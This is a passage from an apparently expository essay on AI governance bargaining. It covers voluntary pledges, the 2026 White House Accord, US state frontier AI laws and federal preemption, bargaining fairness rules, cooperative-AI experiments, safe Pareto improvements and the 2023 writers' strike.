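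Small steps make the first move much less risky. In the original two-developer game, a developer that accepts the limit loses 1 point and its rival gains 3. Suppose the developers can divide the limit into ten equal steps, so that a developer loses 0.1 points with each step it takes and its rival gains 0.3. If the rival doesn't respond to the first step, the developer has lost 0.1 points instead of 1. The step is worth trying if the chance that the rival will match it is more than one in three.

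The rival has a reason to match the first concession, because refusing would save it only 0.1 and could lose it nine further exchanges worth 0.2 each. But if both developers know that the tenth exchange is the last, the rival gains by taking the final concession and giving nothing back. The first developer can foresee this and skip the tenth concession, which removes the rival's reason to match the ninth, and so on back to the first. Osgood's method therefore works better when neither developer knows which exchange will be the last.

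The best-known example of conceding first is President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. By August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. But negotiators had been discussing a ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened both sides, so the treaty was not due to the announcement alone.

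AI developers sometimes hold back on their own. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in late September. Sam Altman said the company was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model at all. For a pause like this to work as Osgood intended, the developer would need to publish conditions that rivals could check and match. Otherwise, rivals can't tell a concession from an ordinary delay.

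Developers also can't adopt some limits in small steps. A company can extend its testing a week at a time, but it can't partly withdraw a model once it has published it for anyone to download.

### The record of voluntary pledges

Companies can also try to move together by signing the same pledge. In 2023, the Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including on outside testing, watermarks and the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Apple joined in 2024. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

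In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On securing model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

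Those scores probably understate what the companies did. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish their evidence, and a company has good reasons not to explain how it guards something as valuable as its model weights. Some signers also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. But the scores can't show that the pledge changed any company's behaviour, because a company gets full marks for something it would have done anyway.

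The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under a simple race model, they would score lowest, because they compete hardest with each other. But they also have more money for safety teams and more people watching them. A public score based on published documents is still weak evidence for a rival deciding whether to trust them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be more precise and require companies to report what they have done, for example six months after signing.

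The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is also voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it had to show in some other way that it met the act's duties on copyright and transparency.

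Selective signing matters less here than it would for a pledge with no law behind it. Meta avoided the code's particular methods but still had to obey the act. In the two-developer game, the law had already removed much of what a developer could gain by refusing alone.

#### The White House Accord

No such law backs the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to set up internal safety controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results.

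A rival developer drafted the Trump AI accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner the week before, and Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta circulated a draft before the signing while Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. A joint pledge was a sensible way to deal with the fear of going first, because no company had to. It also let the companies choose their own limits. Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already doing some of what they pledged or had promised it before.

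The one-page accord contained no penalties or dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and promised the same day never to stifle the technology. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord left open the possibility of turning its steps into law later, but a developer thinking of ignoring it had little reason to expect that soon.

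In December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

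The dates make the accord more useful, because each company can see whether the others have hired an auditor by New Year. But they can't see whether the auditor is any good, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Microsoft and Amazon have no obligations under the accord because they didn't sign it, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch.

Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, seven other companies and six countries. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Wording like "where appropriate" lets a company sign without having decided to concede anything.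 Google and Meta, which had signed in Washington, didn't sign in Paris, and neither did the United States or China.

### How the frontier laws lost clauses and regained some

Unlike these pledges, a law can impose penalties. American states have passed several laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and bargaining over such laws has continued from state to state.

California's Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, was the most ambitious. It would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to be able to shut the models down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure led to serious harm.

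The best argument against the bill came from people who publish open-weight models. A developer can't control what strangers do after they download and modify a model, so the threat of liability might stop it from publishing one. That would also hurt the universities and small companies that build on these models. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules, because the risks were national.

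Before the final vote in August 2024, Wiener agreed to drop plans for a new state regulator, remove criminal penalties for false statements, and limit the state's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it anyway, arguing that focusing on the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

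Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, drew on a report by experts Newsom had convened. The bill relied on disclosure instead of liability. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Newsom signed it in September 2025, even though it still covered only the largest models. He may have cared less about the size threshold than his veto message suggested, or thought it mattered less once the duties were lighter.

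Anthropic endorsed Senate Bill 53 with the same reasoning as in the two-developer game. It said that companies might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the law would make disclosure compulsory for all of them. Endorsing such a law is easier for a company that already publishes most of what the law requires, but that doesn't make the argument wrong, because a company may drop a voluntary practice when a rival gets ahead.

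New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that cut the maximum first fine to $1 million, removed the ban and brought the act much closer to California's law. But New York kept its short deadline for reporting incidents, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives as 72 hours. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, became the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

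| Issue | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) | What returned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | State can sue over serious harm | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules | Nothing in New York, which also relies on fines |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Every year from 2028 in Illinois |
| Size threshold | More than $100 million to train a model | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | New York also adopted the revenue threshold |
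| Reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours in New York |

The audits and the 72-hour deadline came back in different states after Senate Bill 53 passed. By then, companies had less to gain by opposing them. A developer that already has a published framework and staff who report incidents to California doesn't save much by avoiding a faster report to New York. Audits cost more, but Illinois gave companies until 2028 to prepare for them. This resembles Osgood's small steps, except that legislatures are taking them and the companies can't refuse to respond.

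Companies have more reason to keep fighting liability for harm because its cost has no obvious limit. Liability returned in California's law on children's chatbots, but in that case there were identifiable victims whose parents were willing to testify. Nobody can yet identify victims of the kind of catastrophe that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

The change to a revenue threshold may be the most important concession. Revenue is a fair guide to which companies can afford compliance staff, but a poor guide to which models are dangerous. A well-funded laboratory could spend $1 billion on training a model before it has any customers. Senate Bill 1047 would have imposed its full set of duties on that laboratory, while Senate Bill 53 requires it only to report incidents and publish basic information about the model, not a risk framework. Its larger rivals then have the same worry as a developer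 that accepts a limit alone, which is that they must compete with a company that isn't bound by the same rules.

### The threat of federal preemption

Congress could preempt all of these state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. Developers have a serious case for this. They release the same model in every state, so they could face 50 different definitions of a serious incident, and one large state can in effect write the rules for people who never elected its legislators. The states reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace their laws. Removing those laws now would put every developer back in the original game with no penalty.

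The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws out of a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again in November. In December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

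A president can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy organisation EPIC, has raised this objection to each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But a threat to get a law struck down can affect bargaining even if it might fail. Suppose a strong state law would be worth 10 points to a legislature but has a 40% chance of being struck down, so it is worth 6 on average. A milder law worth 7 points, with a 10% chance of being struck down, is worth 6.3 on average, so the legislature would choose it even if no one had won a case.

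Colorado fits this pattern best. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were only part of the pressure, since Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it.

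The evidence from the other states is mixed. Hochul signed New York's weakened law about a week after the executive order, and matching California's law made it harder to complain about a patchwork. But she had already been negotiating the amendments that weakened it before the order. Illinois, by contrast, added audits seven months after the order. Its legislators may have thought the threat was a bluff, or they may have expected federal law to copy what the strongest states had already done.

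#### What Congress has offered

Members of Congress have begun to trade preemption of state AI laws for federal requirements on developers. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would bar states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require the largest developers to undergo an audit twice a year. No state had passed an audit requirement that strict. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

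In July, the sponsors took the part about frontier models out of the draft and introduced it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In return, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

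This is much narrower than what the president wanted. States could keep their rules on protecting children, on their own purchases of AI and on the businesses that use it. But the three areas where they could not keep their rules are the ones that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws cover, so those laws would be affected most.

The bill hasn't moved far. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The November elections then changed who was in a position to wait, because Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). On 19 November, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only those state laws that protect people less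 than it does.

Trahan had signed on to a three-year freeze in June, so this is a big change. The obvious explanation is that her party has a better alternative to agreeing now, since a bill that fails this winter can come back in a friendlier Congress. The companies' position has worsened because a federal floor would give them new national duties without the single rulebook that made those duties worth accepting. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline and Illinois its audits.

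Someone would also have to decide which laws count as more protective. For example, the federal law might require two audits a year by a firm that the developer chooses, while a state requires one audit a year by a firm that the state chooses. A company and a safety group could each argue in good faith that the other's preferred law is weaker. Broadband Breakfast lists who would decide as an unresolved question.

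A bill would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. He might accept national rules if they replaced the state laws he dislikes, but he has little reason to accept rules that leave the strictest of those laws in force. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the White House Accord's first deadline, unless someone in Washington concedes before then.

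## When the parties disagree about what is fair

Two parties can trust each other, want a fair deal and still fail to agree, because they can reasonably disagree about what is fair. A party that sincerely believes in its own standard of fairness may even be less willing to compromise than one that is only haggling.

### Three deals and four rules

Suppose a developer and a government can choose between three fixed packages. Broad release puts a system on general sale with few conditions. Staged release starts with a handful of customers and adds more after each audit. Restricted release limits the system to customers the government approves. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

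| | Developer | Government | Total | Product | Worse-off party gets | Lower share of own best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 100 | 30 | **130** | 3,000 | 30 | 36% |
| Staged release | 60 | 62 | 122 | 3,720 | **60** | **60%** |
| Restricted release | 45 | 84 | 129 | **3,780** | 45 | 45% |

Broad release has the largest total gain, so it is the best option under what philosophers call the utilitarian rule. Restricted release is best under Nash's rule, because it has the largest product of the two parties' gains, by a small margin. Staged release is best under the egalitarian rule, because it gives the most to whichever party does worse.

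The last column is for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, proposed in 1975, which compares what each party gains with the most it could have gained from any available deal. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which applies the rule to machine learning, describes it as equalising relative improvements. The developer's best possible result here is 100 and the government's is 84. No package gives both parties the same percentage of their best result, so the closest equivalent is to choose the package whose lower percentage is highest. This is again staged release, which gives the developer 60% of its best and the government 74%.

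The developer can argue for broad release and the government for restricted release, and each can cite a respectable principle. An outsider could cite two other principles in favor of staged release.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can reward a party for banning an option that the rule would not have selected anyway. Suppose a new law forbids broad release, which lowers the developer's best possible result to 60. Restricted release gives the developer 75% of that, slightly more than the 74% of its own best result that the government gets from staged release. The rule therefore switches from staged to restricted release, and the government gains 22 points. Nash's rule can't be manipulated this way because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

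But Nash's rule can leave a party worse off when its options improve. If cheaper audits made staged release worth 64 points to the government instead of 62, that deal's Nash product would rise to 3,840. The rule would then select staged release, and the government's score would fall from 84 to 64. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoids this problem if the parties can also choose lotteries between deals and each side's best possible result stays the same.

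Nash's rule also favours the party that minds risk less. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) considers two agents dividing one unit of something. One is indifferent to risk, and the other is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of its share. Nash's rule gives the cautious agent a third, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it about 38%. A small developer that can't afford to lose a contract would have reason to prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

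Lotteries between the options would narrow the dispute. A 3 in 11 chance of broad release and an 8 in 11 chance of restricted release would be worth about 60 to the developer and 69 to the government. The government would do better than under staged release, and the developer would do no worse. If every lottery is available, Nash's rule gives about 65–64, the egalitarian rule 65–65 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule 70–59, while the utilitarian rule still gives 100–30.

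A minister is unlikely to decide by lottery who may buy a powerful AI system, and there is also a theoretical objection to doing so. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) points out that a rational decision maker would toss a coin between two deals only if they seemed equally good, and that both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violate this condition. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves that neither rule is consistent with an arbitrator who ranks the alternatives rationally and chooses the best. Economists have had both rules for about half a century or more and still disagree about which to use.

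### Comparing one party's points with another's

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules assume that a point represents the same benefit to both parties. Suppose the government had scored the three deals on a scale three times as large, as 90, 186 and 252. Its preferences would be the same, but the utilitarian rule would now select restricted release, which would have the largest total, and the egalitarian rule would select broad release, which would be best for the worse-off party. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would select the same deals as before.

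That is a strong reason to prefer rules that ignore the scale, but ignoring it completely also seems wrong. Most people would say that a family losing a benefit it lives on loses more than a software company losing one sale, and a rule that can't take this into account leaves out something important about fairness. Yet nobody has a way of measuring such differences that both sides must accept, and each side gains by claiming to care enormously. For organisations, it isn't clear what is being compared, because a government's 84 points stand for millions of people who disagree with one another.

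Researchers who train AI agents to cooperate have the same difficulty. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) warns that when agents have different roles, methods that aim for equal rewards can penalise an agent that is cooperating fully, and can encourage an agent with lower rewards to stop cooperating to close the gap. It suggests measuring each agent's result relative to the range of results possible for that agent. This is close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky approach and has a similar weakness, because the parties can argue about which results were possible.

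Money could provide a common unit. If the developer could hand over 33 of its points, broad release would become a 67–63 deal, which both sides prefer to staged release. They would then argue only about the size of the payment. Payment works well for a dispute about costs, but a government can't easily accept money in exchange for a weaker limit on surveillance, and the people under surveillance probably wouldn't receive it.

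### Agents trained to different standards

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when AI agents with different standards of fairness interact. They use the term "welfare function" for a rule that scores outcomes on behalf of the whole group.

In their simplest bargaining game, two people want to go to a concert together but have different tastes. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach gives the larger total, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin that both can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the Nash product.

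Some demands don't reflect any reasonable standard of fairness. If the choice were between 15–10 and 1–11, a player who insisted on 1–11 couldn't defend it with any welfare function that treats the two players alike. Real negotiators can apply a similar test by asking whether they would still support their principle if the two sides swapped places.

In a more complicated game, two agents move around a grid collecting coins. They can collect some coins only by reaching them together, which produces the largest total payoff but benefits one agent more than the other. Each agent can also collect certain coins alone. A welfare function that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged agent occasionally collect coins alone as compensation. The two comparison games, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin game, each have one obvious way to cooperate.

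The agents learned by trial and error, using one of two methods. In the first, called LOLA, an agent accounts for how its own behaviour affects what the other agent learns. In the second, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent learns to maximise a particular welfare function and punishes a partner that departs from it. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately, as two companies' products might.

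These agents usually cooperated in the two comparison games. In the bargaining games, pairs that followed the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs that followed different ones did much worse. Nobody had given the LOLA agents a standard of fairness, but separate training runs of the concert game settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate.

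In the unequal coin game, a score of 1 meant the best possible result by at least one of the standards, and 0 meant that cooperation had failed. Tit-for-tat agents scored only 0.12 when the first wanted the largest total and the second penalised inequality, but 0.92 when they swapped standards. This is probably because only the disadvantaged agent has any compensation to claim. If it takes a coin as fair compensation, a partner with a different standard may treat this as cheating and punish it. This conflict doesn't arise when the disadvantaged agent never asks for compensation.

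To address this, the researchers made agents norm-adaptive, meaning able to follow more than one standard. Before punishing its partner, a norm-adaptive agent checks whether the partner is following another standard that the agent accepts. If so, the agent chooses again from its list of acceptable standards instead of retaliating. Making only one of the two agents adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was adaptive.

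But flexible agents are easier to exploit. An agent that accepts two standards follows whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. In the three-deal example, a developer willing to use either the egalitarian rule or Nash's would get 45 points with a government that accepts only Nash's, instead of the 60 it would get from staged release. Both sides therefore have a reason to seem inflexible, but if both really are, they get nothing. Stastny and colleagues showed that this trade-off has no complete solution, because an agent flexible enough to do very well with partners who hold different standards gives some of them a reason to exploit it.

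The scores are now mostly of historical interest, because they came from small agents that knew each other's rewards exactly, while today's AI negotiators are mostly language models. Later researchers have tried to build a standard of fairness into the system. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) steers a model towards Nash's solution, partly because models that imitate human deals also learn their imbalances of power. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that training alone can't reliably make agents follow fairness norms, so a separate mechanism should enforce them while the system is running. Such tools could help two parties who already agree on a standard, but they give a developer who favours the largest total no reason to accept Nash's rule.

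*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic objection that scores and rankings leave out people's reasons, which makes a moral disagreement look like a difference in taste. The government's 84 points for restricted release don't show whether it is worried about criminals buying the system or wants control over the industry. If the worry is criminals, the developer could offer to check customers' identities, and the government might then accept broad release. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent values together with their justifications, though they admit that this work is still mostly theoretical.

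Their objection fits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic quite well, because the two sides disagreed about who should decide, and a rule for dividing points can't settle that.

### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

Some disputes about fairness are partly disagreements about what will happen after a system is deployed. A developer that expects its system to work well may think strict limits are unfair, while a government that expects failures may think the same limits are obviously reasonable.

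Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two parties who share a machine but have different beliefs about what it will encounter. He proved that the obvious design, which gives each party's interests a fixed weight, can leave both parties expecting less than they could have had. To avoid that, the machine must judge each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and shift priority over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

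In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an equal split.

The same calculation applies to a deployed system. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of a month without a serious error is 90%, the government thinks it is 60%, and their interests start with equal weight. After each month, the machine multiplies each side's weight by the probability that side gave to what happened. After one month without an error, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.6, or 60–40 in the developer's favour. After two, it is 69–31. If there is a serious error in the third month, the developer's weight is multiplied by 0.1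 and the government's by 0.4, which makes the ratio 36–64 in the government's favour.

Both sides accept the bet in advance because each expects to win, which is also the main reason to be suspicious of it. Once the robot has seen the cake, one person has 30 points and the other has none. If their points are comparable, they have 10 fewer in total than the 40 they would have had by sharing. Being good at forecasting also doesn't make a party's interests more important. A developer that correctly predicts its error rate hasn't earned a greater say over whether the police may use the system, and the people affected never agreed to the bet.

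The method also needs things that governments and companies usually lack. Each side must know what the other believes and have been able to learn from it, which secrecy on both sides often prevents. Someone has to describe each party's interests precisely enough for a machine to pursue them, and make sure neither side lies about its beliefs or alternatives. Critch lists these as open problems. The parties must also agree on the starting weights, which brings back the original argument about fairness. If the developer keeps the error logs, it controls the evidence used to decide who was right.

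In an ordinary contract, the parties could agree to expand the permitted uses after six months without a serious error and to reduce them after any failure. An independent auditor would decide what counts as a serious error or a failure. This clause would adjust the limits in response to evidence without changing whose interests count. A confident developer and a worried government could both like it.

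### Making failure less costly

The parties can also leave the argument about fairness unresolved and reduce the damage if they fail to settle it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a negotiation works that leaves no party worse off, whatever would have happened without the change.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand it, and neither country can predict what the delegates will do. If both demand it with armies, there is a war. The countries therefore agree to forbid armies, so that competing demands can no longer cause a war. But they instruct their delegates to act as if competing demands were still as bad as war, perhaps by paying them accordingly.

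| What the delegates do | Result with armies | What delegates are told it is worth | Real result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| One demands, one yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same choice as before, so they should make the same decisions. If they would have gone to war, both countries are now better off, and otherwise nothing changes. The pretence is necessary because delegates who knew that competing demands were harmless would always demand the desert, so a country that would have got 2 might get only 1.

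The argument relies on two assumptions about the delegates. They never choose an option if another is better for them whatever the other side does, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. The argument also requires that each country's instruction apply only if the other country gives the matching one.

If a developer and a ministry fear that failed talks would end in a ban and a lawsuit, they could agree beforehand that a breakdown will instead lead to a six-month handover to another supplier. They would still reward their negotiators as if the ban and the lawsuit had happened. They could do this without agreeing on what a fair contract looks like.

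The problem is that human negotiators would know the ban wasn't coming. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that proving a delegate really follows substitute goals requires a lot of insight into how it makes decisions. This seems unattainable when the people deciding have their own stake in the result. It may be easier with AI delegates, if both sides can inspect them.

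Their alternative is a token game. Each party secretly writes "insist" or "give way", they reveal their choices together, and a contract specifies what happens next. A court can check whether the parties followed the contract without knowing what anyone was thinking. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the parties. In one of the paper's examples, the contract changes the results like this.

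| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One insists, one gives way | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from an outcome worth 8 to one side and 0 to the other, which the losing side would never choose without compensation. Every new result is half the old one plus 2.5, so the parties have the same reasons to insist or give way as before. Insisting must therefore still be risky. If both insist, the contract uses a lottery that carries out the original −9 disaster 5 times in 12, so a minister would struggle to defend signing it.

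Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested thousands of randomly generated games and found that payments made safe improvements possible much more often. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the parties could divide the gains in more ways. The parties can therefore end up arguing about fairness again. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a party can accept whichever safe improvement the other side proposes and still be no worse off than before, but a party that always does this may get very little of the gain.

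Making failed negotiations less damaging may also encourage tougher demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between advanced AI systems, made this one of the main questions in its April 2026 research agenda. It thinks a party will join such a scheme only if joining doesn't lead the other side to demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies computer programs that make their usual demands first and look for a less damaging outcome only if those demands clash. These programs can read each other's code to check that the demands haven't changed, but a ministry can't check what a company would have demanded without the scheme.

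Both sides must also see the milder fallback as an improvement. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a planned handover looks better for everyone than a blacklisting and two court cases, unless the government wanted to make an example of the company, as Judge Lin thought. A quiet handover would have prevented that. The negotiators would also have needed the authority to bind everyone who could punish Anthropic, including the president, who announced the ban himself.

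## How civil society gains a say

In most of these disputes, each side could withhold something the other needed. A developer can withhold its system, and a ministry can withhold its money or permission. A disability charity that neither builds nor buys AI usually has nothing to withhold, so a developer can ignore it.

Suppose a developer expects a launch to be worth 100 points whether or not a charity approves. An agreement with the charity would add nothing, so the developer has no reason to concede anything. Now suppose the charity can sue, with a 20% chance of winning a judgment that would cost the developer 50 points. The developer would also spend 5 points on lawyers whether it wins or loses. Launching without an agreement is now worth 100 − (0.2 × 50) − 5 = 85 points, so the developer should be willing to give up as much as 15 points to avoid the case.

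### What an outside group can bargain with

A charity's threat to sue works only if the charity can afford the lawsuit. Groups with less money can file briefs in other parties' cases, as outside groups did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A ballot measure threatens a company with a law that its lobbyists can't quietly amend. Bad publicity can drive away customers, and employees can threaten to leave. These pressures are probably why OpenAI changed its surveillance wording within days.

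Expertise gives civil society a say by making an agreement more valuable, rather than by making a refusal more damaging. A charity that knows how a chatbot fails blind users can help the developer fix the problem. But once the charity has explained the problem, the developer can fix it without conceding anything else.

Many groups have neither kind of leverage. *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, found that only 17% of the organisations it surveyed tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. About a third said they would like to. Respondents lacked money and trained staff, and 45% complained that organisations using AI didn't disclose when or how they used it. One respondent in Nigeria said the country had too few experts to audit AI systems, so groups there couldn't credibly challenge the companies and agencies using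 them.

### Negotiators who need approval at home

A group that takes part in negotiations also has to persuade its own side to accept the result. The political scientist Putnam (1988) called this a two-level game. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement at one level, and each negotiator's constituents decide whether to ratify it at the other. Putnam wrote mainly about diplomacy but also gave labour talks as an example. Constituents can ratify or reject an agreement without a formal vote. If a government agrees to an austerity plan and the country's unions refuse to cooperate, the unions have in effect rejected it.

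Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of deals that a negotiator's constituents would ratify. An agreement is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. A negotiator with demanding constituents has fewer concessions to offer, which can cause talks to fail but can also get the constituents a better deal.

Suppose a union and a group of studios are dividing 100 points, and each gets 30 without a deal. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. If the union's members would vote down anything below 60, the studios still prefer 40 to the 30 they get without a deal, so the split moves to 60–40. If the members insist on 75, the talks fail because the studios would get only 25, less than they get without a deal. If the members would accept 45, their vote makes no difference, because the negotiators would already have agreed on 50.

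The studios have to believe that the members would refuse the deal. Members who get 30 without a deal have a good reason to accept 50, even if they dislike it. Putnam quotes a congresswoman who supported a tax bill that worried her because the alternative was "the death of tax reform". A union leader who says "my members will never accept this" may therefore be bluffing. The claim is much more believable if the members stay on strike for months without pay.

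### The writers' strike of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents most of Hollywood's film and television writers. The studios bargain with it jointly, through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). On 1 May 2023, the day before the writers went on strike, WGA (2023) published a chart of both sides' positions. The guild demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use AI output as source material, and that nobody train AI on scripts covered by the guild's contract. The studios rejected all three demands and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

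The studios had a reasonable case for waiting. AMPTP (2023) argued that AI raised hard creative and legal questions that needed much more discussion. Writers wanted to use the technology without losing credit, which was complicated because nobody could copyright AI-generated material. The existing contract already limited the definition of "writer" to people. ChatGPT was only five months old, and *Hollywood screenwriters' deal hints at future labor battles* (Coyle, 2023) reported that the studios would have preferred to leave the subject until 2026.

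By day 113 of the Writers Guild strike, the studios had gone beyond offering meetings and promised that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote any part of a script, according to ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023). The guild rejected that offer too. The strike ended after 148 days with detailed rules on AI.

### What the 2023 contract lets studios do

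The rules are in Article 72 of the agreement, which WGA (2023) published in full. The article defines "literary material", the contract's term for writers' work, in a way that excludes AI-generated text because AI isn't a person. Studios can still generate as much text as they like, although Coyle's summary of the deal, that AI cannot write or rewrite literary material, sounds like a ban on AI scripts.

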